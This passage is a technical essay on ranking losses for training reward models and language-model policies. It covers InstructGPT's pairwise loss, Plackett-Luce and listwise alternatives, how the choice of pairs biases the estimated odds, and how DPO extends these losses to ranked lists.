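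BRIO, a summarization method from 2022, applies a ranking loss directly to the language model that writes the summaries. A summary's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, adjusted for length. For every pair, the better summary must lead by a margin that grows with the distance between the two in the ranking:

$$\sum_{i<j} \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda(j-i) - (s_i - s_j)\bigr)$$

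Here *i* and *j* are positions in the correct ranking, and λ sets the size of the margin. This is RankSVM's hinge loss with a variable margin. With λ = 1, the running example has a loss of 4. A against B contributes 2, and A against C and A against D contribute 1 each, because A's lead over C and D is smaller than the margin. (Log-probabilities can't be positive, but subtracting 3 from every score fixes that without changing the loss.)

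RRHF (2023) trains chatbots on ranked responses with a similar loss that has no margin. In the example, its ranking loss is only 1, all from A against B. Without a margin, the loss corrects wrong orders but doesn't push correctly ordered responses further apart, and it would be zero even if all four scores were equal. RRHF also adds ordinary fine-tuning on the best response, which raises that response's probability.

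Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) also trains the language model to give better texts a higher probability. Its losses include hinge losses on pairs and ranked lists. The original 2022 version scored summaries by their similarity to a reference. A 2023 version used human preferences, including those collected by Stiennon and colleagues.

These three methods came too late to be the source of the reward model loss, which was already in use in 2017. They are more relevant to the later methods that train a policy directly on ranked responses, such as LiPO, which explicitly borrows from search ranking.

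### Borrowing, common ancestry or rediscovery?

The pairwise loss in RankNet and in reward models most likely comes from a shared source, the Bradley-Terry model. The RankNet paper and the 2017 paper both cite Bradley and Terry, and fitting their model by maximum likelihood gives the same formula. Researchers could therefore arrive at RankNet's loss without reading about RankNet.

Direct borrowing is well documented for translation tuning, and for the broader idea of learning a score from rankings, which Akrour and colleagues brought into reinforcement learning. The evidence that reward models borrowed the loss itself is much weaker. Reference lists can't rule it out, because researchers often know about work they don't cite. But InstructGPT's developers had full rankings of up to nine responses, and they used the loss on pairs. Search researchers had built ListMLE for that kind of ranking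 data 14 years earlier. If InstructGPT's developers had been working from the search literature, we might expect them to at least mention the alternatives.

Independent rediscovery is a better explanation for the 2019 softmax loss than for the pairwise loss. The softmax loss matches ListNet and Plackett-Luce mathematically, but the citations give no evidence that it came from either. Even "rediscovery" may be too strong, since the researchers could have extended Luce's rule from two options to four or simply used the standard classification loss.

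## How does InstructGPT train on a ranking of K responses?

InstructGPT's labellers ranked K responses to each prompt. To train the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into all the pairwise comparisons it implied, applied RankNet's loss to each comparison, and averaged the losses for each prompt.

### From a ranking to a loss

About 40 contractors labelled responses to 33,000 training prompts, some of which came from users of OpenAI's models and others from the contractors themselves. For each prompt, a contractor rated four to nine responses from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether they gave harmful advice, and then ranked them all. The loss uses only the ranking. Contractors could mark responses as tied, but InstructGPT's training excludes ties. RankNet's loss can handle a tie by using a target probability of one half.

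With four responses to every prompt, the rankings would contain 198,000 pairs. With nine, they would contain about 1.19 million.

The reward model is a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single score. A reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable, and the reinforcement learning stage would have required much more compute.

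For one prompt with *K* ranked responses, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i \text{ above } j} \log \text{sigmoid}(s_i - s_j), \qquad \binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

In the running example, this is the same mean loss of 0.374 as for RankNet.

Lambert explains that dividing by the number of pairs balances the prompts. Without the division, a prompt with nine responses would contribute 36 terms and one with four would contribute 6, so the first would count six times as much. Cao and colleagues had raised the same problem in web search, where queries with many documents dominated pairwise training. The drawback is that a prompt gets no extra weight for the additional work of ranking nine responses, since each comparison from a ranking of nine has a weight of 1/36, compared with 1/6 for a ranking of four.

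The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a loss summed over all the pairs in a ranking "listwise", but each term depends on only one score difference. Adding a fifth response to the example would reduce the weight of each existing pair from 1/6 to 1/10 without changing the pairs' relative weights.

### Why shuffling the pairs caused overfitting

Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all these comparisons into one data set, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They explain that each response takes part in *K* − 1 separate updates. With nine responses, one pass uses every response eight times, and the model overfits when it trains on the same data more than once.

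The comparisons from one ranking also share responses. In the running example, A beats B, C and D. If those three comparisons land in different batches, the model trains on A three times, each time as the winner. It can lower its loss by memorizing a high score for that text, which won't help it judge responses to new prompts.

The remedy was to keep all the comparisons from a prompt together as one element of a batch. Each batch contained 64 prompts, so it held up to 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. The model scores each response once, and the training step uses those scores to calculate the loss on every pair and update the weights. Each response then contributes to only one update per pass through the data. In the running example, that update combines an upward push of 0.187 on A's score with downward pushes of 0.094 on B, 0.020 on C and 0.073 on D.

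Ouyang and colleagues report that this greatly improved validation accuracy and loss, but they give no numbers. They also don't give the batch size of the shuffled run, which makes the cause of the improvement harder to identify. With 64 prompts per batch, one pass takes about 516 updates. With 64 shuffled comparisons per batch, it would take between 3,100 and 18,600. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from making fewer updates, each on more comparisons.

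The paper doesn't report trying a listwise loss either. A Plackett-Luce loss would have kept each prompt's responses together automatically, because its first stage uses all *K* scores at once.

### The same shortcut as RankNet

Keeping the pairs together also saves computation. For a ranking of nine responses, running each of the 36 pairs separately would take 72 forward passes, two per pair. InstructGPT needs nine, one per response. In general, it reduces the number of passes by a factor of *K* − 1. (The paper compares its method with 36 passes, counting each pair as one pass.)

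This is essentially the factorization that Burges and colleagues published for RankNet in 2006.

| Step | RankNet | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Each document for a query, once | Each response to a prompt, once |
| Compare | Compute a gradient for each pair from its two scores | The same |
| Combine | Add up each document's gradients | Add up each response's gradients and divide by the number of pairs |
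| Go backward | Once per document | Once per response |
| Update the weights | After each query | After 64 prompts |

The combining step had to be worked out by hand for RankNet, but modern training software does it automatically when a program computes all the pair losses from one set of scores.

The change made RankNet faster to train. For InstructGPT, the less frequent updates were important in themselves, because they stopped the model from revisiting the same response in update after update.

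### How noisy are the rankings?

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. At that rate, two people ranking the same nine responses would disagree on about 10 of the 36 pairs. A second group, hired without the screening test the first group had passed, agreed 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that stricter screening would have removed the disagreement.

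Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model could predict the preferences of labellers it had not been trained on. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group. Accuracy was only slightly lower for the held-out labellers, at 69.6%, than for the labellers used in training, at 72.4%.

The reward model's accuracy of 72.4% may be close to the best possible, since no model can predict random disagreement between labellers. If labellers judge independently and every pair is equally difficult, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that each labeller gives the majority answer 83.6% of the time, because 0.836² + 0.164² ≈ 0.726. A perfect model would also score 83.6%. But if some pairs are obvious to everyone and labellers choose at random on the rest, a perfect model would score only 72.6%. Real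 pairs probably fall between these extremes, so the reward model was between 0 and 11 percentage points below the best possible score, assuming that its accuracy and the agreement rate were measured on similar pairs.

### Do developers still collect rankings?

Many recent open reward models start with pairs of responses instead. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA data set of more than 40,000 comparisons, each between two responses to the same prompt from different language models. Three to five people say which response is better, and whether it is slightly better, better or much better. The researchers keep the three judgments that agree most, and discard the pair if even those differ widely. The labelling effort goes into judging each pair several times, rather than into ranking more responses per prompt as in InstructGPT.

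*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) presents an earlier data set produced by the same procedure. Filtering raised agreement in that data set from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of that rise is automatic, because the filter removes judgments that disagree.

Other projects rely less on new human labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million pairs, largely from public data sets, and used human labels to guide language models in selecting 26 million of them. *Olmo 3* (2025) creates some of its pairs without a judge, by treating a response from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It trains the policy directly on the pairs.

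If each prompt has only one pair of responses, a shuffled pass uses each response only once. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on such pairs, still got its best results from a single pass. But of the 18 best reward models trained for *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, eight were trained for two passes. Two passes over such pairs use each response twice, compared with eight times in one shuffled pass over rankings of nine.

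Researchers still collect rankings. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) asked people to rank five responses from chatbots playing fictional characters, then trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on three different selections of pairs. The table applies each selection to the running example.

| Selection | Pairs from A, B, C, D | Mean loss | Pairs from five responses |
|---|---|---|---|
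| Neighbors | A–B, B–C, C–D | 0.584 | 4 |
| Best and worst | All except B–C | 0.423 | 7 |
| All pairs | All six | 0.374 | 10 |

Training on neighboring pairs teaches the model fine distinctions but little about large differences in quality. People agree most on pairs that include the best or worst response, but using only those pairs leaves out distinctions among the responses in the middle. Using all pairs keeps all of this information, though some of it is redundant. The choice of pairs can even reverse the direction of an update. If the model compares C only with its neighbors, B and D, the net effect is to raise C's score, but with all pairs, the added comparison with A is enough to lower it instead.

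A few projects have trained on the ranking as a whole, such as the chatbot Starling, whose reward model used a Plackett-Luce loss.

### Choosing pairs for a model that compares

Some developers now use generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment before giving a score. The one in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) takes two responses together, describes their strengths and weaknesses, and scores both. InstructGPT's shortcut doesn't work here because each score depends on the pair and can't be reused in other comparisons. During policy training, each prompt has 16 responses, so comparing every pair would take 120 judgments.

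*Nemotron 3 Nano* instead arranges the responses in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes 16 judgments. Each response's reward is its average score across its two comparisons. With four responses, A would be compared with B and D but not C, so a response's reward depends partly on its position in the circle.

Later projects differ in which responses they compare. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) went back to comparing all pairs to get a better training signal. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer judgments. It picks one response at random and compares every other response with it in both orders, which would take 30 judgments for 16 responses. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares every response with the same fixed answer from another company's model, so the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of responses.

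### Do other losses or ratings work better?

When labellers say how strongly they prefer a response, most developers keep only the direction. Wang and colleagues tested two ways to use the strength *m*, which is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. One subtracts it from the score difference as a margin, and the other multiplies the loss by it:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \text{sigmoid}(s_i - s_j - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \text{sigmoid}(s_i - s_j)$$

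Suppose a labeller considers B much better than D in the running example. B already scores three points higher, so the ordinary loss is only 0.049. The scaled loss is 0.146, while the margin loss is 0.693 and still pushes the scores apart with a gradient of magnitude 0.5. Like LambdaRank, the scaled loss multiplies a pair's gradient by a weight, but the weight comes from the labeller instead of the pair's positions in the ranking.

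The researchers also trained a model to predict numerical helpfulness ratings of the same responses, using squared error. All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The table gives their scores on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of 2,985 comparisons.

| Training loss | Trained from scratch | Trained after the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
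| With margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Ratings only | 93.0 | – |

Ratings and scaled comparisons performed about equally well, since the 0.3-point gap between them is smaller than the benchmark's sampling error of roughly half a point. Combining them worked best. The plain loss did worse than ratings, but it also used less information because it ignored the strength of each preference.

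With smaller models, ratings had a clearer advantage. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) used the same two kinds of label and found that training on ratings beat Bradley-Terry training by a large margin, though by much less for the stronger models it tested. Results on other tasks are mixed. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) cites work on mathematical reasoning and speech quality in which training on pairs beat predicting scores directly.

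Margins have not become standard. Meta used one for Llama 2 but, according to Lambert, removed it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as training scaled up. Liu and colleagues compared reward models built on Gemma-2-27B and found that every modified loss gave a lower average score than the original, though they caution that this may not hold for other models.

Better data made a larger difference in their experiments. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the initial model. Having people check pairs under a detailed protocol, with search engines and other tools, raised the average score from 71.0 to 74.2. Their final models used the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and the best ranked first on RewardBench 2 with 84.1%.

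A clear gain on a reward model benchmark may not produce a better chatbot. *RewardBench 2* used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. When the reward model and the policy came from the same model family and had similar training prompts, reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality.

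## What is lost when a ranking is split into pairs?

InstructGPT's loss treats the comparisons from one ranking as separate judgments, although they all come from one person ordering one list. Training on all the pairs still recovers the right scores, but it takes somewhat more data than training with the Plackett-Luce loss. If only some of the pairs are used, the scores can be wrong even with unlimited data.

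### Why using all the pairs works

Suppose that people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, and take any two responses *i* and *j* from a longer list. The model fills the ranking from the top, and at some stage it picks one of the two for the first time. Whatever else is still available at that stage, the odds of picking *i* rather than *j* are $\gamma_i$ to $\gamma_j$, the ratio of their strengths. So

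$$P(i \text{ anywhere above } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j} = \text{sigmoid}(s_i - s_j)$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, give an equivalent description of the model that works like a race. Each item gets a random finishing time from an exponential distribution with mean $1/\gamma_i$, and the ranking is the order of finish. Adding a runner doesn't change which of two others finishes first.

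The pairwise loss is a sum over pairs, so its average is the sum of the average losses for each pair, even when the pairs depend on each other. For each pair, the average cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. The true scores achieve this for every pair at once, so they also minimize the total. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove this for InstructGPT's loss in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They also connect the two fields by calling this kind of reward model training a learning-to-rank algorithm and citing the ListNet and ListMLE papers.

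A smaller example makes the probabilities easy to check. Three responses X, Y and Z have strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives the six possible rankings these probabilities:

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 45.0% |
| X, Z, Y | 15.0% |
| Y, X, Z | 25.7% |
| Y, Z, X | 4.3% |
| Z, X, Y | 6.7% |
| Z, Y, X | 3.3% |

X is above Y in three of the rankings, which have a total probability of 66.7%, so the odds are 2 to 1, the same as 0.6 to 0.3.

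The pairs are still not independent. If three different people each judged one of the three pairs, their answers would form a cycle one time in seven, which can't happen in a ranking. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) points out that under Plackett-Luce, comparisons are independent if they have no response in common. A ranking of nine responses therefore contains 36 comparisons, but at most four that are independent of one another. Even four may be too many. If a list contained several copies of the same two responses, Plackett-Luce would treat each copy of the comparison as a separate judgment, but Wang, Liu and Jin doubt that a person would judge them independently.

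### How much data splitting costs

Zhu and colleagues prove that both losses lead to the true scores as the number of rankings grows, but that the Plackett-Luce loss has a lower asymptotic variance. In other words, its estimates vary less from one large data set to another. Their formulas don't make the size of the difference obvious, but it is easy to calculate when all *K* responses have the same true score. The ratio of the two variances is then

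$$\frac{\text{variance with all pairs}}{\text{variance with Plackett-Luce}} = \frac{4(K+1)(K - H_K)}{3K(K-1)}, \qquad H_K = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}$$

For *K* = 2 the losses are the same, so the ratio is 1. For *K* = 4 the ratio is 1.065, so the pairwise loss needs 6.5% more rankings to reach the same accuracy.

The table shows the share of a full ranking's information that each kind of training uses, where information is the inverse of the variance.

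| Training signal | *K* = 4 | *K* = 7 | *K* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 94% | 89% | 88% |
| Only which response is best | 39% | 19% | 14% |
| One random pair | 26% | 11% | 8% |

Splitting a ranking into pairs loses little information compared with collecting less of the ranking. The share kept by using all pairs falls as lists get longer, but never below 75%, and people can't rank very long lists anyway. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask people to rank no more than seven options. When the true scores differ, the loss depends on which gap we estimate. For X, Y and Z, splitting raises the variance by 0.5% for the gap between X and Y, 6% for X and Z, and 9% for Y and Z.

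If the equal-score figures applied to InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, the Plackett-Luce loss would have been worth roughly 2,000 to 5,000 extra ones.

Keeping only the favorite loses more. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) tested this with simulated driving and a simulated moon lander, where a program learned a reward function from 25 questions. The program learned significantly faster from full rankings than from the favorite alone, and ranking three options worked as well as choosing the best of five. This seems plausible, because three options can be ranked in six ways, while choosing the best of five has only five possible answers.

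### Zhu and colleagues' simulation and bounds

Zhu and colleagues compared the two losses on artificial rankings of four and nine items. They drew the items' features and the true reward weights from a three-dimensional Gaussian and used 10 to 500 rankings. Both errors shrank with more rankings. The Plackett-Luce loss had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine items than with four. The paper shows the errors only as curves, but the pattern matches the table above, where splitting loses 6% of the information with four items and 12% with nine.

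Their guarantees for finite data point the other way. These are upper limits on the error that hold with probability 1 − δ. For *n* rankings and *d* features, and leaving out a small regularization term, they are

$$\text{pairs: } C_1 \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \text{Plackett-Luce: } C_2\, K^2 \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on how large the rewards can be. The factor *K*² is 16 for four responses and 81 for nine. Zhu and colleagues think that it comes from a loose analysis rather than from a real weakness of the Plackett-Luce loss. The case of two responses supports this, because the two losses are then identical, yet the second limit still contains an extra factor of 4. So the finite-data limits are no reason to prefer splitting.

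The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. This is like freezing a language model and training only the last layer of the reward model, whereas InstructGPT's reward model was trained in full. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' bound on the error contains a term that doesn't shrink as the data grows, and they leave open how to remove it. The true scores still minimize the average pairwise loss, but training a real network isn't guaranteed to find them.

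More accurate scores may not lead to a better policy either. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however much data there is. Some responses appear too rarely in the data for their rewards to be estimated reliably. The remedy, needed with either loss, is to lower the estimated rewards of those responses.

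Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, extend the theory to lists of different lengths and to items that appear in very different numbers of lists. They present splitting rankings into pairs as a way to save computation at the expense of some accuracy. For reward models, splitting saves almost no computation, since the pairwise and full-ranking losses both need only one score per response.

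### Why the choice of pairs matters

Some projects train on only part of each ranking, such as neighboring responses or the best and the worst. The table shows the odds that X ranks above Y when training counts the pair only in rankings where the two are in the chosen positions. The true odds are 2 to 1.

| Pairs that count | X above Y | Y above X | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.7% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
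| Neighbors | 51.7% | 29.0% | 1.78 |
| Best against worst | 15.0% | 4.3% | 3.50 |
| Best against each of the others | 60.0% | 30.0% | 2.00 |
| Worst against each of the others | 21.7% | 7.6% | 2.84 |

Using only neighboring pairs makes X look weaker than it is, because only close results count. When X loses to Y, it usually still beats Z and finishes right behind Y, so the loss counts. When X beats Y, Z is more likely to finish between them, and then the win doesn't count. Using only best-against-worst pairs makes X look stronger than it is, because Y's win over X counts only if X comes last. That is rare, since X must also lose to Z.

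More data can't correct these errors. A Bradley-Terry model trained on all the neighboring pairs puts the odds of X against Y at 1.68, because it also has to fit the other two pairs. It puts the odds of X against Z at 4.2, when the true odds are 6. Trained on best-against-worst pairs, it puts the same two odds at 3.5 and 13.5.

The order of the three responses is right in both cases, so a benchmark that only checks which response scores higher might not reveal the problem. But reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps, for example when a higher reward is traded off against the penalty for moving away from the original model. Dividing all the scores by a constant wouldn't restore the right gaps, because best-against-worst training stretches the gap between X and Y by 81% but the gap between Y and Z by only 23%.

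Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013) prove in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that a selection of pairs from a ranking is consistent if and only if, for every two items, the odds that one beats the other among the selected pairs equal the true odds. Using all pairs meets this condition, but using only pairs of neighbors in the ranking does not, unless all the items are equally strong.

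Khetan and Oh describe a rule from this line of research: if training compares the item in some position with any item below it, it must compare it with all the items below it. The reason is that the Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing one item over everything that is left. Comparing the best item with each of the others follows the rule because it covers the whole first choice, while comparing it only with the worst item breaks the rule by leaving out its other comparisons.

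The neighboring pairs that Ding and colleagues tried also break the rule. Their set of pairs that include the best or worst of five responses breaks it too, because it compares the second response with the fifth but not with the third or fourth.

Data sets for training a policy directly on pairs differ in whether they follow this rule. The chatbot Zephyr (2023) was trained on pairs drawn from four scored responses per prompt, with the best matched against one of the other three at random. This follows the rule on average, because each of the three is equally likely to be the opponent. SimPO (2024), a method for training on pairs without a separate reward model, has been used with the best and worst of five sampled responses, which breaks the rule. How much this matters depends on how noisy the rankings are. If the judge were a program that always gave the same order, the rankings wouldn't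 follow Plackett-Luce, and there would be no true odds to recover.

Weights can introduce the same bias. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) allows each pair of positions to have its own weight. If we use all the pairs from X, Y and Z but give the best-against-worst pair double weight, the odds of X against Y rise from 2 to 2.17. An item's comparisons with everything below it can safely have any weight, as long as they all have the same one. A loss that gives more weight to pairs further apart in the labelled ranking therefore distorts the gaps. This matters less in search, where LambdaRank's weights are meant to improve the order at the top of the page, not to recover the true odds.

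### When labellers give only part of a ranking

Khetan and Oh also warn that using all the pairs can give inconsistent results, but their warning applies to incomplete rankings, so it does not contradict the proof for InstructGPT's loss. If a labeller only says which response is worst, the available pairs compare that response with each of the others, and the table above shows that these pairs give odds of 2.84 instead of 2.

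The exact Plackett-Luce likelihood avoids this bias, but computing it requires adding up the probabilities of all the rankings that fit the answer. If a person reveals only which item is in tenth place, the nine items above it could be in any of 362,880 orders. Khetan and Oh's faster method keeps only the items whose exact position is known and compares each of them with everything below it. The method can weight positions differently, which affects its accuracy but not its consistency.

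Ties can also create incomplete rankings. Suppose a labeller puts A first and D last, and calls B and C equal. Dropping the tied pair, as InstructGPT does, leaves the same five comparisons as the best-and-worst selection. This doesn't prove that InstructGPT's scores are biased, because the theory assumes the positions of the ties are fixed in advance, whereas real labellers presumably tie responses that seem equally good.

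Splitting incomplete rankings into pairs can also lose a lot of accuracy. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) offers a compromise that keeps some comparisons between groups of items but takes more computation.

When rankings are complete, using every pair is the safest choice. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rankbreaking* extends the analysis to other models of how people rank and gives a general condition under which no other selection of pairs works.

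### When rankings don't follow the model

Azari Soufiani and colleagues compared using all pairs, only neighboring pairs, and the full Plackett-Luce likelihood on up to 1,000 simulated rankings. They fitted the pairs with a faster method than RankNet's loss. Using all pairs was slightly more accurate than using the full likelihood in most comparisons, and using only neighboring pairs was the least accurate. The full likelihood is better in theory, but it may not be more accurate on a data set of this size.

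The full likelihood performed best on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, followed by all pairs and then neighboring pairs. But the test favored the full likelihood, because the researchers treated the Plackett-Luce fit to all 5,000 rankings as the truth. They also note that the Plackett-Luce model doesn't describe the sushi rankings well.

When the model is wrong, the two losses can lead to different scores even with unlimited data. In the earlier example, 40% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 60% put A last. Both losses produce the order B, C, A, but the odds of B beating A are 2.7 under the Plackett-Luce loss and 2.0 under the pairwise loss. The labellers' preferences give odds of 1.5. The pairwise loss is closer here, probably because it fits the pairwise preferences directly.

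### Reward models trained on whole rankings

The best-known example for chatbots is Starling, released in 2023 by a Berkeley team that included Zhu and Jiao. The team trained its reward model on Nectar, a data set of about 183,000 prompts, each with seven responses ranked by GPT-4. Splitting these rankings would give 3.8 million pairs, but the team used whole rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss from the theory paper. Starling shows that this loss can train a useful reward model for a chatbot. It is weak evidence that the loss is better than splitting, because Starling also differed from other chatbots in its data and starting model.

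*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared whole rankings with pairs more directly, using simulated robot arms. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, ranked three to five pictures of a robot's attempts at a time by progress on the task. One reward model was trained on the whole rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss, and another on all the pairs from rankings collected in the same way. Each reward model then guided the robot's training. The table gives the average success rate over five runs, with Plackett-Luce first and pairs second.

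| Task | 3 pictures | 4 pictures | 5 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 74% / 83% | 86% / 84% | 81% / 89% |
| Close a door | 40% / 44% | 48% / 52% | 54% / 47% |
| Press a button | 22% / 36% | 41% / 45% | 26% / 7% |

Pairs did better in six of the nine comparisons, and the overall averages are almost equal, at 52% for Plackett-Luce and 54% for pairs. Katkuri and colleagues emphasize the button task with five pictures, where Plackett-Luce won by 19 points. That result was barely significant on its own (*p* = 0.045), and not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (*p* = 0.405).

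The experiment was too small to detect the difference the theory predicts. With three to five items, splitting a ranking into pairs should lose only a few percent of the information, while the standard errors of these success rates are as high as 22 percentage points. Still, given these results, neither loss is likely to have a large, consistent advantage on these tasks.

Katkuri and colleagues also summarize a 2025 study by Lee, Yi and Oh. In theory, longer rankings make Plackett-Luce training more efficient, but in the study's experiments, splitting the same rankings into pairs gave better results and took less computation.

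The choice of pictures had a much larger effect than the choice of loss. In a small test on the drawer task, the Plackett-Luce model received only one ranking of three pictures per training round. The robot succeeded 27% of the time on average over three runs when the pictures were chosen at random, and 93% of the time when they came from different stages of the task.

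## How does direct preference optimization extend to ranked lists?

Developers train a reward model to improve a policy, but *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip that model and train the policy directly on comparisons. The method, DPO, keeps the reward model's loss but takes the scores from the policy's own probabilities. Losses from search ranking, including those for whole lists, can use these scores to train the policy too.

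### From a reward to a log-ratio

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF starts from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model after fine-tuning on worked examples. It looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

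Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is a response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

This problem has an exact solution. Take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by their total so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

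Substituting this into the objective gives β log *Z*(*x*) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is lowest, at zero, when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

Suppose a prompt had only four possible responses, with rewards of 1, 2, 0 and −1, and the reference model gave each a probability of 25%. With β = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 23.7%, 64.4%, 8.7% and 3.2%, the same as Luce's choice rule would. With β = 2, the best policy stays closer to the reference model, at 27.6%, 45.5%, 16.7% and 10.2%.

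For a real language model, nobody can compute *Z*. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible responses of 100 tokens. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The unknown term depends only on the prompt. In the four-response example with β = 1 it is 1.054, and the log-ratios are −0.054, 0.946, −1.054 and −2.054, each exactly 1.054 below the reward. A Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. Replacing π\* with the policy in training gives DPO's loss for a preferred response *w* and a rejected response *l*:

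$$L = -\log \text{sigmoid}(s_w - s_l), \qquad s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is RankNet's loss with a new kind of score. If the scores in the running example are log-ratios of this kind with β = 0.1 (Rafailov and colleagues' default), then A's score of 1 means that the policy is e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times as likely as the reference model to write A. For a 200-token response, that is an average increase of only 5% in each token's probability.

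DPO's gradient for each response's log-probability is β times RankNet's gradient for that response's score, so comparing A and B raises A's log-probability and lowers B's, each with a gradient of magnitude 0.073.

Using log-ratios as rewards doesn't restrict which preferences the model can express. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response some probability, then among all the rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one is the log-ratio of a valid policy. This fixes the zero point, which is arbitrary for a reward model. A policy also can't raise the log-ratio of every response at once, because its probabilities must add up to 1.

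The DPO paper already included training on rankings split into pairs. In its film-review experiment, the researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and made all six pairs from each group. Their published code takes one log-probability per response and a separate list of pairs, so the model can process each response once and reuse the result across pairs, as in RankNet and InstructGPT.

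### The prompt term cancels at every stage

The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking from several softmax choices, and the same cancellation works in each. If every reward is a score plus a constant *c* = β log *Z*(*x*), the probability of the correct choice at stage *k* is

$$\frac{e^{s_{y_k} + c}}{\sum_{m=k}^{K} e^{s_{y_m} + c}} = \frac{e^{c}\, e^{s_{y_k}}}{e^{c} \sum_{m=k}^{K} e^{s_{y_m}}} = \frac{e^{s_{y_k}}}{\sum_{m=k}^{K} e^{s_{y_m}}}$$

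The negative log-probability of the whole ranking is then

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{\exp\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x)}\right)}{\sum_{m=k}^{K} \exp\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_m \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_m \mid x)}\right)}$$

Rafailov and colleagues derive this loss in an appendix, citing Plackett and Luce, but report no experiments with it. The loss is ListMLE with log-ratios as scores. In the running example it is again 1.923, and with β = 0.1 it pushes the log-probability of A up by 0.076 and C up by 0.007, and pushes B down by 0.049 and D down by 0.034.

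The argument covers any loss that stays the same when every score for a prompt shifts by the same constant, including the hinge loss, ListNet's loss and the lambda-weighted loss. It doesn't cover pointwise losses, because leaving out β log *Z*(*x*) changes their value.

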